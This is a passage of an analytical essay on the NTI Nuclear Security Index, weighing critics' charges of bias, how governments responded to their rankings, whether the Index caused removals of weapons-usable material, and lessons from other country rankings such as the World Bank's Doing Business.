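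Their complaint about scales is partly a misunderstanding. The researchers convert each indicator's points to a percentage before applying a weight, so a longer scale makes no difference when each subject has its own indicator. Scale length does matter between questions within one indicator, a problem NTI later ran into. By 2023 its indicator on terrorism and crime had three questions scored from 0 to 4 and one yes-or-no question, on terrorist groups inside the country. The researchers gave the yes-or-no question 8 points instead of 1 so that the others would not overwhelm it.

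The argument about insulation is harder to judge. A special department with its own budget and police may well avoid everyday corruption, but it may also go unchecked by auditors. Corruption was worth four points in the 2023 index, and nobody has evidence on how well it predicts theft by nuclear workers.

The 2012 framework had eight questions on voluntary commitments, worth one point each, with a maximum of five points. Five of the questions rewarded participation in American programmes or in groups with American or other Western founders, although Russia co-founded one of them. They included the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition that intercepts suspicious shipments, and a US Department of Energy programme that installed radiation detectors at foreign borders. A government that avoided all five could earn at most three points. Sastry and Nayan said that this treated Western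 clubs as equal to international institutions, and that a country could skip the treaties, join the clubs and come out ahead. NTI replied that treaties counted twice as much as voluntary commitments.

The objection was fair in 2012, but NTI has since dealt with most of it. It has dropped the two programmes just named, and its 2023 list has nine questions. Four of them cover giving money to the IAEA's security fund, sending a minister to its conference, reporting incidents to its database and sitting on its guidance committee. Because the score is capped at six points, a government could avoid the three remaining groups that the critics disliked and still get full marks. Joining voluntary groups instead of treaties would also earn a government fewer points. In 2023 the treaties were worth 6.3 points and the legal framework for the Amended CPPNM another 4.2, while all the voluntary commitments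 together were worth 4.2.

One of those three groups is the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains people who run security at nuclear sites. A country that contributes to it earns a point. When Sastry and Nayan asked why, NTI answered that it "helped found WINS and believes in its mission". They replied that NTI was free to promote the institute but could not then claim to be objective. This is their strongest objection, but the question was still in the index in 2023. The point adds at most 0.7 to the overall score, and the limit of six often makes it worth nothing. Still, NTI is giving governments credit for supporting an organisation it helped to create, and using a panel of experts does not make that look neutral.

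**A hidden agenda.** Sastry and Nayan suspected that the Index served to promote the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, an American programme that moved HEU out of other countries. NTI said that it had championed the programme but had not included it in the framework, which the critics accepted and which is literally true. But a country that sends its HEU back to the United States scores better on the size of its stock, and the 2023 researchers also counted such a transfer as evidence that a stock was shrinking. So the Index rewards the removals that the programme was set up to carry out. NTI openly wants countries to give up their bomb material, so this is hardly a hidden agenda, but readers should know that the score reflects that goal.

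**Complacency.** Sastry and Nayan feared that countries known to be vulnerable to terrorism would point out that Japan or India ranked only a place or two above them. They presumably had Pakistan in mind, which ranked three places below India.

### How much of a low score a government can change

Sastry and Nayan's most serious charge is that the Index repeats an old division between rich and poor countries. They quote a heading from NTI's own report, "Wealthy and Democratic States Score Higher". NTI doesn't dispute the pattern. Theft scores in 2023 had a 0.76 correlation with income, so income could account for a little over half of their variation.

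That pattern alone can't show bias, because rich countries may guard their material better. A fairer test is to count the points a government can gain without becoming richer. The table divides the 100 points of the theft ranking, using the 2023 weights.

| What earns the points | Points | How soon a government could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Small stock, few sites and little transport; stability, good government, low corruption, little terrorism or crime | 30 | Usually decades, and partly outside its control |
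| A shrinking stock; an independent regulator | 13 | A few years, against powerful interests at home |
| Rules on guarding, stocktaking, staff and cyber defence; laws that carry out treaties | 38 | One to three years |
| Treaties, voluntary commitments, published reports and IAEA circulars | 19 | Months to a few years |

A country with no points in the first row and full marks in the rest would score 70, which is more than the 66 the United States got in 2026. No country scores zero on all the factors in the first row, so a poor and unstable country with a large stock could score above 70. India's published score in the 2020 edition was 41. If the weights were close to those of 2023, conditions that its government could not soon change explained at most 30 of the 59 missing points, and at least 29 came from the other three rows.

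Sastry and Nayan do not discuss India's lack of an independent regulator, one of the weaknesses that most lower its score. In 2023, having one was worth 7.8 points, and NTI has repeatedly urged India to establish one. India's Comptroller and Auditor General recognised the problem the Index had identified in August 2012, four months after their paper, when it reported that the country's atomic regulator was legally subordinate to the central government.

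Pakistan provides the best evidence against the claim that a country's wealth decides its score. It is poorer than India and has suffered more political upheaval, yet by the 2014 edition it ranked above India. In 2020 it gained seven points, the largest rise among material-holding countries, and scored 47. Most of the gain came from new regulations, which raised its mark for Security and Control Measures by 25 points. That category makes up 27 per cent of the total score, so the increase added almost seven points. Pakistan's government did not have to make the country richer or reduce its stock of material, which was growing.

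An Indian analyst could reasonably use the same example to argue that the Index made Pakistan look safer than the evidence allowed, which is close to the complacency that Sastry and Nayan predicted. Pakistan continued to produce material for weapons, and its score rose because officials wrote better rules, though NTI can't see how well anyone follows them. Giving more weight to factors such as terrorism and the size of the stock would make the score reflect danger better, but poor countries would be less able to improve it. Publishing separate subtotals for danger and effort would avoid this trade-off.

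Some smaller advantages do depend on money. Governments had to pay for four of the nine voluntary commitments in 2023: contributions to WINS and the IAEA's fund, help for other countries, and a training centre. A fifth, the Global Partnership, is mainly a group of donors. A poor country that made only the other four would lose about 1.4 points, which is small compared with the 38 available for rules and laws.

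### Who pays, who scores and who advises

Ted Turner pledged $250 million to NTI at the start, and it has since depended largely on foundations and wealthy individuals, many of them American. Warren Buffett, for example, backed the $50 million that NTI pledged in 2006 for a reserve of reactor fuel under the IAEA's control. NTI, an American organisation, decides what counts as good security for the Index and pays a British company in the London-based Economist Group to do the research and apply the standard. The company has a reputation to protect, but as NTI's contractor it is not independent.

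The international panel is the main answer to the charge of Western bias. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the 2026 panel's 14 members by employer. Five work for institutions in Canada, Britain, Norway and the United States. Others work for organizations in Argentina, India, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea. The Indian member, Ruhee Neog, directs a research institute in New Delhi, and Sitara Noor, one of the two members at American institutions, is Pakistani. No member is listed with an institution in China or Russia, although both countries were represented on the 2012 panel.

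For 2026, NTI also consulted a group of 11 people on political and criminal risks. Neog, Noor and the members from Argentina and Nigeria sat on it, as did someone from a South African security company. This mix was sensible because poorer countries have most reason to suspect prejudice in the Risk Environment category. The two cybersecurity advisers, by contrast, were both American.

A diverse panel helps only to the extent that its advice has influence. Members only advise, in a personal capacity, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says that taking part does not imply endorsement of the Index. Two members work for governments of countries that the Index rates, one in Argentina's security ministry and one for Nigeria's national security adviser. In 2012, Sastry and Nayan questioned whether a nuclear physicist could judge legal systems and social conditions, and whether anyone had checked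 that the experts agreed with each other. NTI could respond by publishing how much members' preferred weights differed before the discussion that settled them.

NTI can defend the Index better by pointing to its questions than to the nationality of its advisers. Many of the questions come from the CPPNM, Security Council resolutions and the IAEA's recommendations, which governments from every region negotiated. The United States has not done especially well either, coming only thirteenth in the first edition and in 2026 suffering the largest fall that NTI has recorded. The parts that NTI chose for itself are harder to defend, especially the point for WINS. Dropping that question would barely change any country's score, and it would remove the critics' best example.

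## What governments did after being ranked

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) publishes the Index to get governments to act. In NTI's announcement of the first edition in 2012, Page Stoutland, one of the project's leaders, suggested that countries going to the Seoul summit use it to "define future commitments". In 2016 Sam Nunn, quoted by NTI, said the Index's purpose was "not to award gold medals".

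The public record of what governments did after being ranked is patchy. Some have advertised good ranks, some have worked with NTI, and some have tightened rules that the Index scores. A few people, including the two researchers in New Delhi, have disputed the results. The two countries with the most bomb material have said little. Nearly all the evidence comes from NTI, which gains if the Index looks influential, or from governments, which gain if their ranks look deserved.

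### Advertising a good rank

In January 2016 NTI's new sabotage ranking placed Finland first among 45 countries, ahead of Australia, Canada, Britain and Japan. That spring governments brought progress reports to the last Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington. According to Erin Dumbacher, who worked at NTI, Finland's report "touted its scores" and also called for "continuous improvement of the state nuclear security regime". Dumbacher is the only source for this account. If it is accurate, Finland used its rank about as well as a government can, because it took credit and acknowledged that it still had work to do.

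On 23 September 2026, eight days after the seventh edition appeared, The National reported that the United Arab Emirates had placed fourth on sabotage. Gulf News quoted Hamad Al Kaabi, who heads the country's Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, as saying the result demonstrated "the effectiveness and strength of the UAE's regulatory framework". NTI's evidence can support the claim that the framework is strong, at least on paper, but not that it is effective. The Gulf News report doesn't mention that armed forces had attacked the country's only nuclear power station.

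The UAE's rise from 66 to 86 for Security and Control Measures is still the clearest improvement that any government has publicised. NTI gave the country 65 in 2020, under an older set of questions, so its score had apparently barely changed between 2020 and 2023. Gulf News describes the 2023 figure for the support ranking as recalculated but doesn't say the same of the 66. NTI normally recalculates all earlier scores, so the 66 is probably comparable with the 86. If it isn't, some of the 20-point rise came from NTI's new questions rather than from new rules.

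Other governments have publicly supported the Index. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero co-hosted the launch of the 2026 edition, on the margins of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. NTI's announcement, *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership*, lists as speakers a British official, the head of Senegal's radiation protection authority and the chairman of Jordan's Atomic Energy Commission. Their presence suggests that some officials find the Index useful, including some from countries with small nuclear programmes or none. But Britain is one of the 22 countries in the theft ranking. Although co-hosting a launch is different from paying for research, it gives a badly ranked government an easy way to complain of bias. NTI could avoid this by launching the Index without a government it scores.

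### Changes that raised a score

NTI has recorded many cases in which a government changed a rule or invited inspectors and its score then rose. The table lists the better documented ones.

| Country | What it did | Edition | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Adopted new security regulations | 2020 | NTI, repeated by the Pakistani press |
| Belgium | Recognised security culture in official documents and required sites to assess it | 2023 | NTI |
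| Belarus, Britain | Hosted reviews by foreign experts | 2023 | NTI |
| Finland, Switzerland | Made joint exercises with outside forces annual | 2026 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| United Arab Emirates | Tightened rules on plant protection, cybersecurity, vetting and preparedness | 2026 | The regulator and NTI, through Gulf News |

In every row, somebody reports that a government acted and that NTI gave it credit, but no official says that the Index was the reason. Al Kaabi, for instance, attributes the Emirati result to a "long-standing commitment". Finland made its exercises annual some years after promising continuous improvement, but it may have had its own reasons, such as its long border with Russia.

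Pakistan's gain received the most attention at home. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan 'most improved' country in nuclear security* (2020) highlighted praise from Laura Kennedy, a retired American diplomat, and quoted NTI's view that new laws produce "durable boosts" in a country's score. NTI reasons that a law stays in force after the officials who wrote it have left. That is a good reason to reward laws, although the American case now shows that a government can undo a decades-old arrangement in a year.

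Governments seem to follow the parts of NTI's advice that suit them. NTI found that eight countries increased their stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material between the 2020 and 2023 editions: Britain, France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Britain and Pakistan both improved on something the Index measures while increasing the amount of material that could be stolen. Over the same period, 11 of the 22 countries holding such material scored lower on the assurances they give other countries, and only Belarus and Britain scored higher. The pandemic probably explains part of the decline, since foreign experts could hardly travel in 2020 and 2021.

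### How many points each reform would earn

NTI has tried to make the Index work as a to-do list. From the start, anyone could test the effect of reforms in the spreadsheet, and the 2016 edition came with a "score simulator" on the website. NTI later added a simpler tool to each country's page. It groups the questions into "scenarios", such as strengthening cybersecurity, and ticks the measures the country already has. For each scenario, it shows how many points the country's overall score would gain if the government adopted the missing measures. On the home page of the 2026 edition, NTI invites visitors to "see what my government can do".

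The table covers one such page, which NTI published before the 2026 edition. The last two columns use the 2023 weights to show the most points each scenario could earn in the two rankings for countries with less than a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material.

| Scenario | Points shown | Most it could earn, support ranking | Most it could earn, sabotage ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to IAEA circulars on nuclear security | 12 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
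| Require measures against insiders | 6 | Not counted | 6.0 |
| Join or support at least six of nine voluntary initiatives | 5 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Require measures against cyberattack | 5 | Not counted | 5.4 |
| Publish rules and reports, host foreign reviews | 4 | Not counted | 6.2 |
| Strengthen security culture | 3 | Not counted | 3.6 |

The page shows no points for ratifying treaties, presumably because the country had already ratified them all.

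If NTI used the 2023 weights, the page must mix two rankings, because subscribing to the circulars could not earn 12 points in the sabotage ranking and the insider rules do not count in the support ranking. So the country evidently has a reactor or similar facility but little or no bomb material. It had subscribed to none of the circulars and had almost none of the insider rules.

In the sabotage ranking, which covers protecting the plant, a full set of rules against dangerous staff is worth nearly 50% more than signing up to the circulars. But an official reading the list would naturally conclude that signing up is worth twice as much as the rules. NTI could prevent this mistake by printing a separate gain for each ranking.

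Subscribing to circulars also takes much less work and money than tightening insider rules. A government subscribes to a circular by informing the IAEA. For full marks it must subscribe to INFCIRC/869, on putting nuclear security recommendations into practice, INFCIRC/908, on insiders, and any three of eight others. A foreign ministry could do this in a few weeks. To earn the six points for insider rules, the regulator has to write requirements for drug tests, repeat vetting and constant surveillance, the operator has to pay for them, and staff may well object.

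Countries that subscribe to the circular INFCIRC/869 promise to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations and to host foreign reviews periodically. A country that kept this promise would be safer than one that only adopted a rule on cyber assessments, but nobody enforces the promise. INFCIRC/908 is the oddest case, because a country could earn points in the index for promising measures against insiders without adopting any.

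A government can also use a scenario to find changes that raise its score with little effort, such as Belgium's mention of security culture in a document. The tool shows that six voluntary initiatives are enough, so an official short of time will probably pick the six easiest.

The list is still useful to an official who wants reform. A regulator trying to persuade an interior ministry to run background checks on plant workers can show the minister, in plain words, which rule is missing and how that affects the country's score. Without the tool, someone in the regulator's office would have to work this out from the spreadsheet, and most small regulators don't have the staff.

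Countries also run out of easy points. NTI's page for a country that was already doing well showed no points left to gain from treaties, circulars and voluntary initiatives. The country could still gain three points for openness and foreign reviews, two for insider rules (three on another country's page), and one each for cybersecurity and security culture. The temptation to pursue easy points is therefore greatest for countries near the bottom, whose guards and vetting also most need attention. NTI could reduce this temptation by listing measures in the order a security specialist would adopt them, regardless of points.

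It is hard to tell how many officials plan reforms this way. Dumbacher thought it "clear the Index helped clarify their priorities" in countries such as Australia and Finland, but she named no priority that changed. Those two countries also had less to learn from the list than almost any other.

### The United States after its fall

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) blamed the record American fall in 2026 mainly on the reduced independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Neither NTI's summary nor the SBS report includes a reply from the American government. The government may have replied elsewhere, and it has had only three weeks to respond, but the administration had little reason to contest the finding because it had changed the commission on purpose.

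The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that promotes advanced reactors, describes three aspects of the commission's independence. A 1974 law separated it from the Department of Energy, whose job includes promoting nuclear power. The president nominated its five members and chose the chair, but could appoint no more than three from one party and could not dismiss any of them without cause. The commission was also free to write its own rules.

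President Trump weakened all three when he remade the commission. Christopher Hanson, the Democrat he dismissed, said the president had given no cause. The limit on party membership is still in force, and the commission now has a 3–2 Republican majority, the largest the law allows, according to Camacho.

The administration promises less red tape and wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Somebody who shares that goal could see the old commission as an obstacle and accept a lower score in order to remove it. Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the NRC, takes a milder view of the commission's own conduct. In an article that The National Interest summarised in its newsletter, he argues that it has sped up licensing while "working to preserve the independence and technical rigor" that the public relies on. Burns and NTI could both be right, because staff can try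 hard to stay independent after the legal protections have gone. But the next White House instruction will test that independence, so NTI is right to score the protections.

On 3 April 2026 the NRC disclosed that it would phase out its "force-on-force" inspections, in which mock attackers try to get past a plant's guards. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that often criticises the industry, explains that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress required such a test at every operating power reactor every three years. *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* (roughly, "Commando-style security drills at US nuclear plants are being scrapped"), from the Turkish news outlet Habertürk, gives the fullest account of both sides. The NRC began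 the tests in 1991 and will run them until 2028, after which the plants will stage their own and the NRC will oversee them.

The NRC argues that security at American plants is already strong. It also says that the exercises will become training instead of pass-or-fail tests, which will greatly reduce worries about conflicts of interest. A plant does have less reason to cheat when nothing depends on the result, but the regulator can then no longer use the result to judge whether the guards can stop an attack, which was the purpose of the inspections. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, with the NRC as a passive spectator.

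An older case at a government site supports Lyman's worry. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, the uranium complex that three activists broke into in 2012, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a test. If that could happen in an exercise on which the guards' reputation depended, a plant that writes its own scenario can easily write one that its guards can handle.

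The commission has also cut the money and staff time for inspections. The law firm Morgan Lewis puts the reduction at about 50 per cent for security and 38 per cent for safety. These figures are probably sound, since the firm was summarising the decision for its clients. On 23 June the NRC proposed a revision of its security regulations, about 250 pages long, following a presidential order of May 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the proposal, described it in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) as a way to save reactor owners money. The final rule could differ from the proposal.

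The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received in May 2025. GAO considers the security of radioactive sources, which can be used to make a dirty bomb, an urgent area.

All of this happened before NTI published its ranking on 15 September, so none of it was a reaction to the score. The latest criticism, Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026), appeared five days earlier.

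The end of the NRC's mock attacks may never affect the United States' place in the Index's sabotage ranking. NTI gives credit for rules that require regular and realistic tests. If American rules still require each plant to hold an exercise, a researcher could fairly give that credit whether the attackers work for the regulator or for the plant. NTI could fix this by asking who runs the test and whether a plant can fail it.

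NTI wants the United States to reverse its decline "urgently". An independent regulator was worth 7.8 points in 2023, but those points are unlikely to persuade a White House that has spent more than a year dismantling that independence, and they would not appear on any list of easy gains. The finding is more useful to members of Congress, or to foreign regulators that had copied the NRC. The administration could also dismiss the source, because Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI, was Secretary of the Army under President Biden. Her foreword to the report describes a historic gap in American and Russian leadership.

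### Russia

It is harder to tell whether Russia has responded. SBS quotes no Russian official, but one could have commented in the Russian press without foreign newspapers noticing. Silence would be consistent with Russia's failure to return NTI's forms for the 2023 edition. The United States did not return them that year either, when its score was much higher, so failing to respond is weak evidence of whether a government dislikes its rank.

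NTI attributes Russia's seven-point fall to suspended cooperation and new production of weapons-usable material, which are also deliberate policies. They are part of Russia's confrontation with the West and its plans for its arsenal and reactors, and nuclear security officials probably had little say in them. An official at the Russian regulator could still use NTI's list to tighten vetting or cyber defence without a foreign partner. Outsiders might not hear that the list had prompted the change, and a Russian official would have good reason not to credit an American organisation.

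## Whether the Index caused the changes

Between the 2012 and 2018 editions, ten countries gave up all or nearly all of their weapons-usable nuclear material, and many others tightened their rules. NTI was publishing the Index in those years, but national leaders were also holding summits on nuclear security, and the United States was paying to ship this material out of other countries. An official who wrote a stricter rule in 2013 could have been responding to any of these, or to the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

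The possible causes began and ended at different times, which helps to separate their effects. The removals began in the 1990s, the summits ran from April 2010 to April 2016, and the Index has appeared since January 2012, so it played no part in anything a government had already arranged by the end of 2011. If the Index influences governments by itself, they should have kept improving after the summits ended in 2016. Where NTI added a question about a rule in a later edition, that rule should also have spread faster after the addition than before.

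The most obvious way to test whether the Index caused the changes would be to compare rated countries with unrated ones. But NTI rates every country known to hold a kilogram of material and every country with a power reactor, which leaves no unrated group to compare them with.

### Who removed the material from ten countries

Most of the material was fuel for research reactors. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied other countries with reactors, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium. Engineers usually have to convert a reactor to low-enriched fuel or shut it down before removing the uranium. The old fuel, some of it intensely radioactive, then goes back to the country that supplied it.

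In May 2004 the US Department of Energy combined its separate efforts of this kind into the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, under its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Soviet-supplied fuel went to Russia, mostly at American expense, and American fuel went to the United States. The dates below come from announcements by the NNSA and the White House.

| Country | Last material gone | How | Earlier steps |
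|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | March 2012 | Shipped to the United States | Agreement at the April 2010 summit |
| Ukraine | March 2012 | Shipped to Russia | Promise at the April 2010 summit; shipments that year |
| Sweden | March 2012 | Plutonium shipped to the United States | Shipment less than eleven weeks after the first edition |
| Austria | December 2012 | Shipped to the United States | American offer, open since 1996, to take back such fuel |
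| Czech Republic | Spring 2013 | Shipped to Russia | Large shipment in 2007 |
| Vietnam | July 2013 | Shipped to Russia | Shipment of unused fuel in 2007 |
| Hungary | November 2013 | Shipped to Russia | Large shipment in 2008 |
| Uzbekistan | September 2015 | Shipped to Russia | Shipments in 2006 |
| Argentina | Early 2016 | Blended down to low-enriched uranium | Conversion of a research reactor before 2012 |
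| Poland | September 2016 | Shipped to Russia | About 450 kilograms shipped in 2009 and 2010 |

The Index can't have started most of these removals. Mexico and Ukraine had made their promises almost two years before NTI published it, and five other countries had already sent material away. Sweden's case is nearly as clear, because eleven weeks is too short to arrange the licences, containers and ship for a plutonium transfer. Of the first seven countries, only Austria's dates leave much room for doubt, but the American offer to take its fuel was already sixteen years old.

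The pace didn't change much either. According to NTI (2014), 26 countries and Taiwan had removed all or most of their material since 1992. Twenty of those 27 had done so before the Index's first edition. Nine did so from 2008 to 2010 (three a year), none in 2011, and seven in 2012 and 2013 (three and a half a year). In April 2009 President Obama had also promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and the NNSA was working to that deadline when the last seven removals took place.

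Countries that didn't want to give up their material kept it, whatever their score. Belarus agreed in December 2010 to send away its highly enriched uranium, then suspended the agreement in August 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions on it. South Africa holds roughly 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from the weapons programme it abandoned. Douglas Birch and R. Jeffrey Smith (2015), of the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Obama had pressed South Africa's president to give up the uranium and that South Africa had refused. Both countries were still in the theft ranking in the sixth edition, in 2023.

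The Index may still have had a small effect. A ministry that was already planning a removal had some reason to finish before NTI collected data for the next edition, and a minister could use a better score to defend the expense at home. There is no evidence that this happened, and NTI does not claim it. Its 2014 report credits the recent removals mostly to the summits, along with technical advances that let more countries do without highly enriched uranium.

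NTI has a much better claim to have helped cause a removal ten years before the Index's first edition. In 2002 the authorities in Belgrade were willing to release 48 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium from the Vinča institute, but they also wanted help with the decaying spent fuel there, which the American government could not fund. NTI removed that obstacle by promising up to $5 million for the spent fuel, and the uranium was flown to Russia that August.

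### Other gains before 2014

The three most improved countries in the second edition were Belgium, Canada and Japan. According to NTI, Japan had set up a new, independent regulator after Fukushima and strengthened its measures against insiders. Belgium had passed new security legislation and joined a treaty, and its stock had begun to shrink because it had decided to give up nuclear power. Canada had put the IAEA's new transport guidelines into its regulations and ratified two treaties. Japan would surely have reformed its regulator without a ranking, and the Index did not cause Belgium's decision to give up nuclear power. But the Index might have hastened changes such as joining the treaties and updating Canada's regulations.

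NTI also attributes twelve score gains in eight countries directly to promises made at the 2010 and 2012 summits. Countries made the April 2010 promises before the Index existed. The Index could have influenced the March 2012 promises, which came two months after its first edition, but NTI doesn't say how many of the twelve gains came from each summit.

### The trend from 2012 to 2026

| Edition | What NTI found | What else was happening |
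|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Seven countries had cleared out their material, and 13 of the 25 remaining holders had cut their stocks over four years | Two summits; Obama's four-year effort |
| 2016 | One more country had cleared out; rules on guarding material had not improved since 2014 | A third summit; Russia's annexation of Crimea and its break with American security programmes |
| 2018 | Two more countries had cleared out | The last summit, in 2016 |
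| 2020 | Fewer countries were improving in all three rankings | No summits; the start of the pandemic |
| 2023 | The median score of material-holding countries had fallen for the first time | Russia's invasion of Ukraine; few foreign reviews during the pandemic |
| 2026 | The American score had fallen by a record ten points and the Russian by seven, while 12 countries kept improving | Fighting near nuclear plants; the White House's orders to the American regulator |

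The usual account is that progress slowed because the summits ended, and NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* (2020) suggests the same. Since 2018, fewer countries than before had raised their scores in each ranking, and their average gains were smaller. More countries' scores had fallen in the support and sabotage rankings.

But the slowdown had started earlier. NTI (2016) reported no improvement since 2014 in on-site protection, stocktaking, insider threat prevention, transport security or the ability to respond to an attack. The rules that matter most at a nuclear site stayed the same even though the Index was in place, fifty-three heads of state and delegations had met in The Hague during that period, and another summit was about to begin. NTI's later description of "substantial improvements between 2012 and 2018" can also be true, because countries could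 raise their totals by joining treaties and voluntary groups without changing their rules on guards.

Progress might also have slowed for other reasons. Governments probably made the easy changes first. By 2016 nearly all the countries willing to give up their material had done so, and most of the rest either had nuclear weapons or had a use for the material. The United States and Russia, working together, had paid for or carried out much of the earlier work, but their cooperation collapsed after 2014, and Russia stayed away from the last summit.

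The 2.5-point fall in the median in 2023 is weaker evidence about the Index than it looks. According to NTI, the Risk Environment category got worse in 12 of the 22 material-holding countries, compared with 5 in the previous edition. NTI cites growing political instability and illicit activity, which no nuclear regulator controls. The category made up 16 per cent of the score, so it would have had to fall by about 16 points to explain the whole drop, which is unlikely in a typical country, but it must explain part of it. The median of 22 scores is also the midpoint between the eleventh and the twelfth, so it shows little about either end of the table.

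The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says that more countries began requiring joint exercises between site guards and outside forces during the late 2010s and early 2020s. NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries without material in the Global South (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America) rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023, the largest gain of its kind since the summits. In 2022, members of the Amended CPPNM held their first review conference, and more than 100 countries took part (NTI 2023). Treaties and the laws that carry them out make up much of the support ranking, so a conference that drew foreign ministries' attention to the treaty could well have produced that gain in scores. The same ministries also had access to the Index, but they had it in earlier years too, so access alone doesn't explain why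 scores rose more in this period.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's praise in 2026 for 12 countries as a driving force calls for similar caution. Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is one of them. Some countries will have improved in any edition, so a rater who picks them out afterwards will always have leaders to praise. A more informative test would be to name 12 promising countries now and see in 2029 whether they had done better than similar ones.

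This record suggests that the summits did more than the Index to bring about the changes. A summit gave each leader a deadline and an audience, and a leader with nothing to announce risked embarrassment. Officials could use the Index to decide what to announce, but after 2016 far fewer announcements were due. The record is also consistent with the Index having had no effect. Either way, a rater who wants governments to act should publish shortly before a meeting where they have to report something. NTI is trying to do this again by directing its 2026 advice at the revision of INFCIRC/225 and at the treaty's next review conference in 2027.

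### What research on other rankings has found

Political scientists have studied several other country ratings more closely than the Index. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons's *Politics by Number* (2015) examines whether the US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report made governments more likely to pass a law against human trafficking. Since 2001 the department has sorted countries into tiers by their efforts against trafficking, and in 2004 it added a watch list for countries in danger of dropping to the lowest tier.

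Kelley and Simmons could compare rated with unrated countries because the department's first report covered only 82 countries, with 12 in the top tier, 47 in the middle and 23 at the bottom. It added others over the following years. For a long time the department included a country only if it had evidence of a significant number of victims, which it took to mean 100 or more. Kelley and Simmons used statistical models of how long each country took to criminalise trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to do so once they were in the report, and that those on the watch list were more likely to do so than others.

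The department didn't choose countries at random, which weakens the comparison. A government with hundreds of known victims might have legislated anyway, and a United Nations protocol adopted in 2000 put pressure on all countries to do so. The watch list result helps address this problem, because a country that had just received a warning was responding to something more specific than a general trend.

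An American embassy also presents the trafficking report to the government concerned, and a country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid. NTI has no embassies and no aid to withhold. Its index is more like the Aid Transparency Index, in which Publish What You Fund, a small British charity, rates how openly aid agencies publish their spending. In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver compared agencies' openness before and after they joined that index, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They found that the rating changed some donors' behaviour, mainly through the professionals inside the agencies, who learned from each other and cared what their peers thought.

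This is the best reason to think the NTI Index could work without any means of enforcement. Nuclear regulators also form a small professional community whose members meet at the IAEA and know one another's reputations. But an aid agency can improve its rating by publishing data it already has, while a regulator who wants constant surveillance has to persuade a power company to pay for it.

A rating can also move effort away from whatever it leaves out. James Bisbee and colleagues (2019) studied the Millennium Development Goals, which set a target for primary schooling but none for secondary. They found that governments had favoured primary schools at the expense of secondary schools, and that the governments least accountable to voters had done so most. A nuclear regulator with ten staff that spends a year on measures the Index rewards has less time for other measures.

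### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* was the most influential ranking. In 2003 the Bank began publishing data on how easily a company could register, get a building permit or pay taxes in each country, and in 2005 it added a ranking. By 2019 the ranking covered 190 economies. Like the NTI Index, it relied mainly on written rules.

In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined how governments behaved around the time the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking appeared, and how newspapers and officials used it. They found that governments responded to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their rank. India set up a programme across several ministries and ranked its own states against each other. It rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

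They also wanted to know why a government would care about its ranking, since the Bank had no authority over business law. In an experiment, they gave American portfolio managers varying information about a country's ranking, and the managers viewed the country more favourably when its ranking was better. This supports the idea that governments expect a good rank to bring in money, though the experiment measured opinions, not investments. In a working paper for the Bank, Dinuk Jayasuriya (2011) found that countries that climbed the ranking received more foreign direct investment on average, but the link was not statistically significant when he looked only at developing countries.

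No comparable group reads the NTI Index. Investors don't choose a country for its rules on staff vetting, although an insurer or a reactor company might take some interest. The lack of such readers probably limits the Index's influence more than any fault in its method.

Despite the success of *Doing Business*, there were doubts about what had changed. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the time a procedure legally required, according to *Doing Business*, with the time companies in the same countries said it took. The legal figures predicted the companies' experience poorly. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa (2018), at the Center for Global Development in Washington, recalculated the rankings with an unchanged method and found that much of India's early rise came from changes in the method. NTI's backscoring protects the Index from the second problem, but the first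 is just as serious for the Index, because nobody can survey the people who try to break into plutonium stores.

Some of the data then turned out to be false. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the ranking after its staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, affecting Azerbaijan, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Bank hired a law firm, WilmerHale, whose September 2021 report concluded that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on staff over China's place in the 2018 edition. At the time the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. China would have fallen to 85th place, but staff changed some of its data to keep it at 78th. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in her post.

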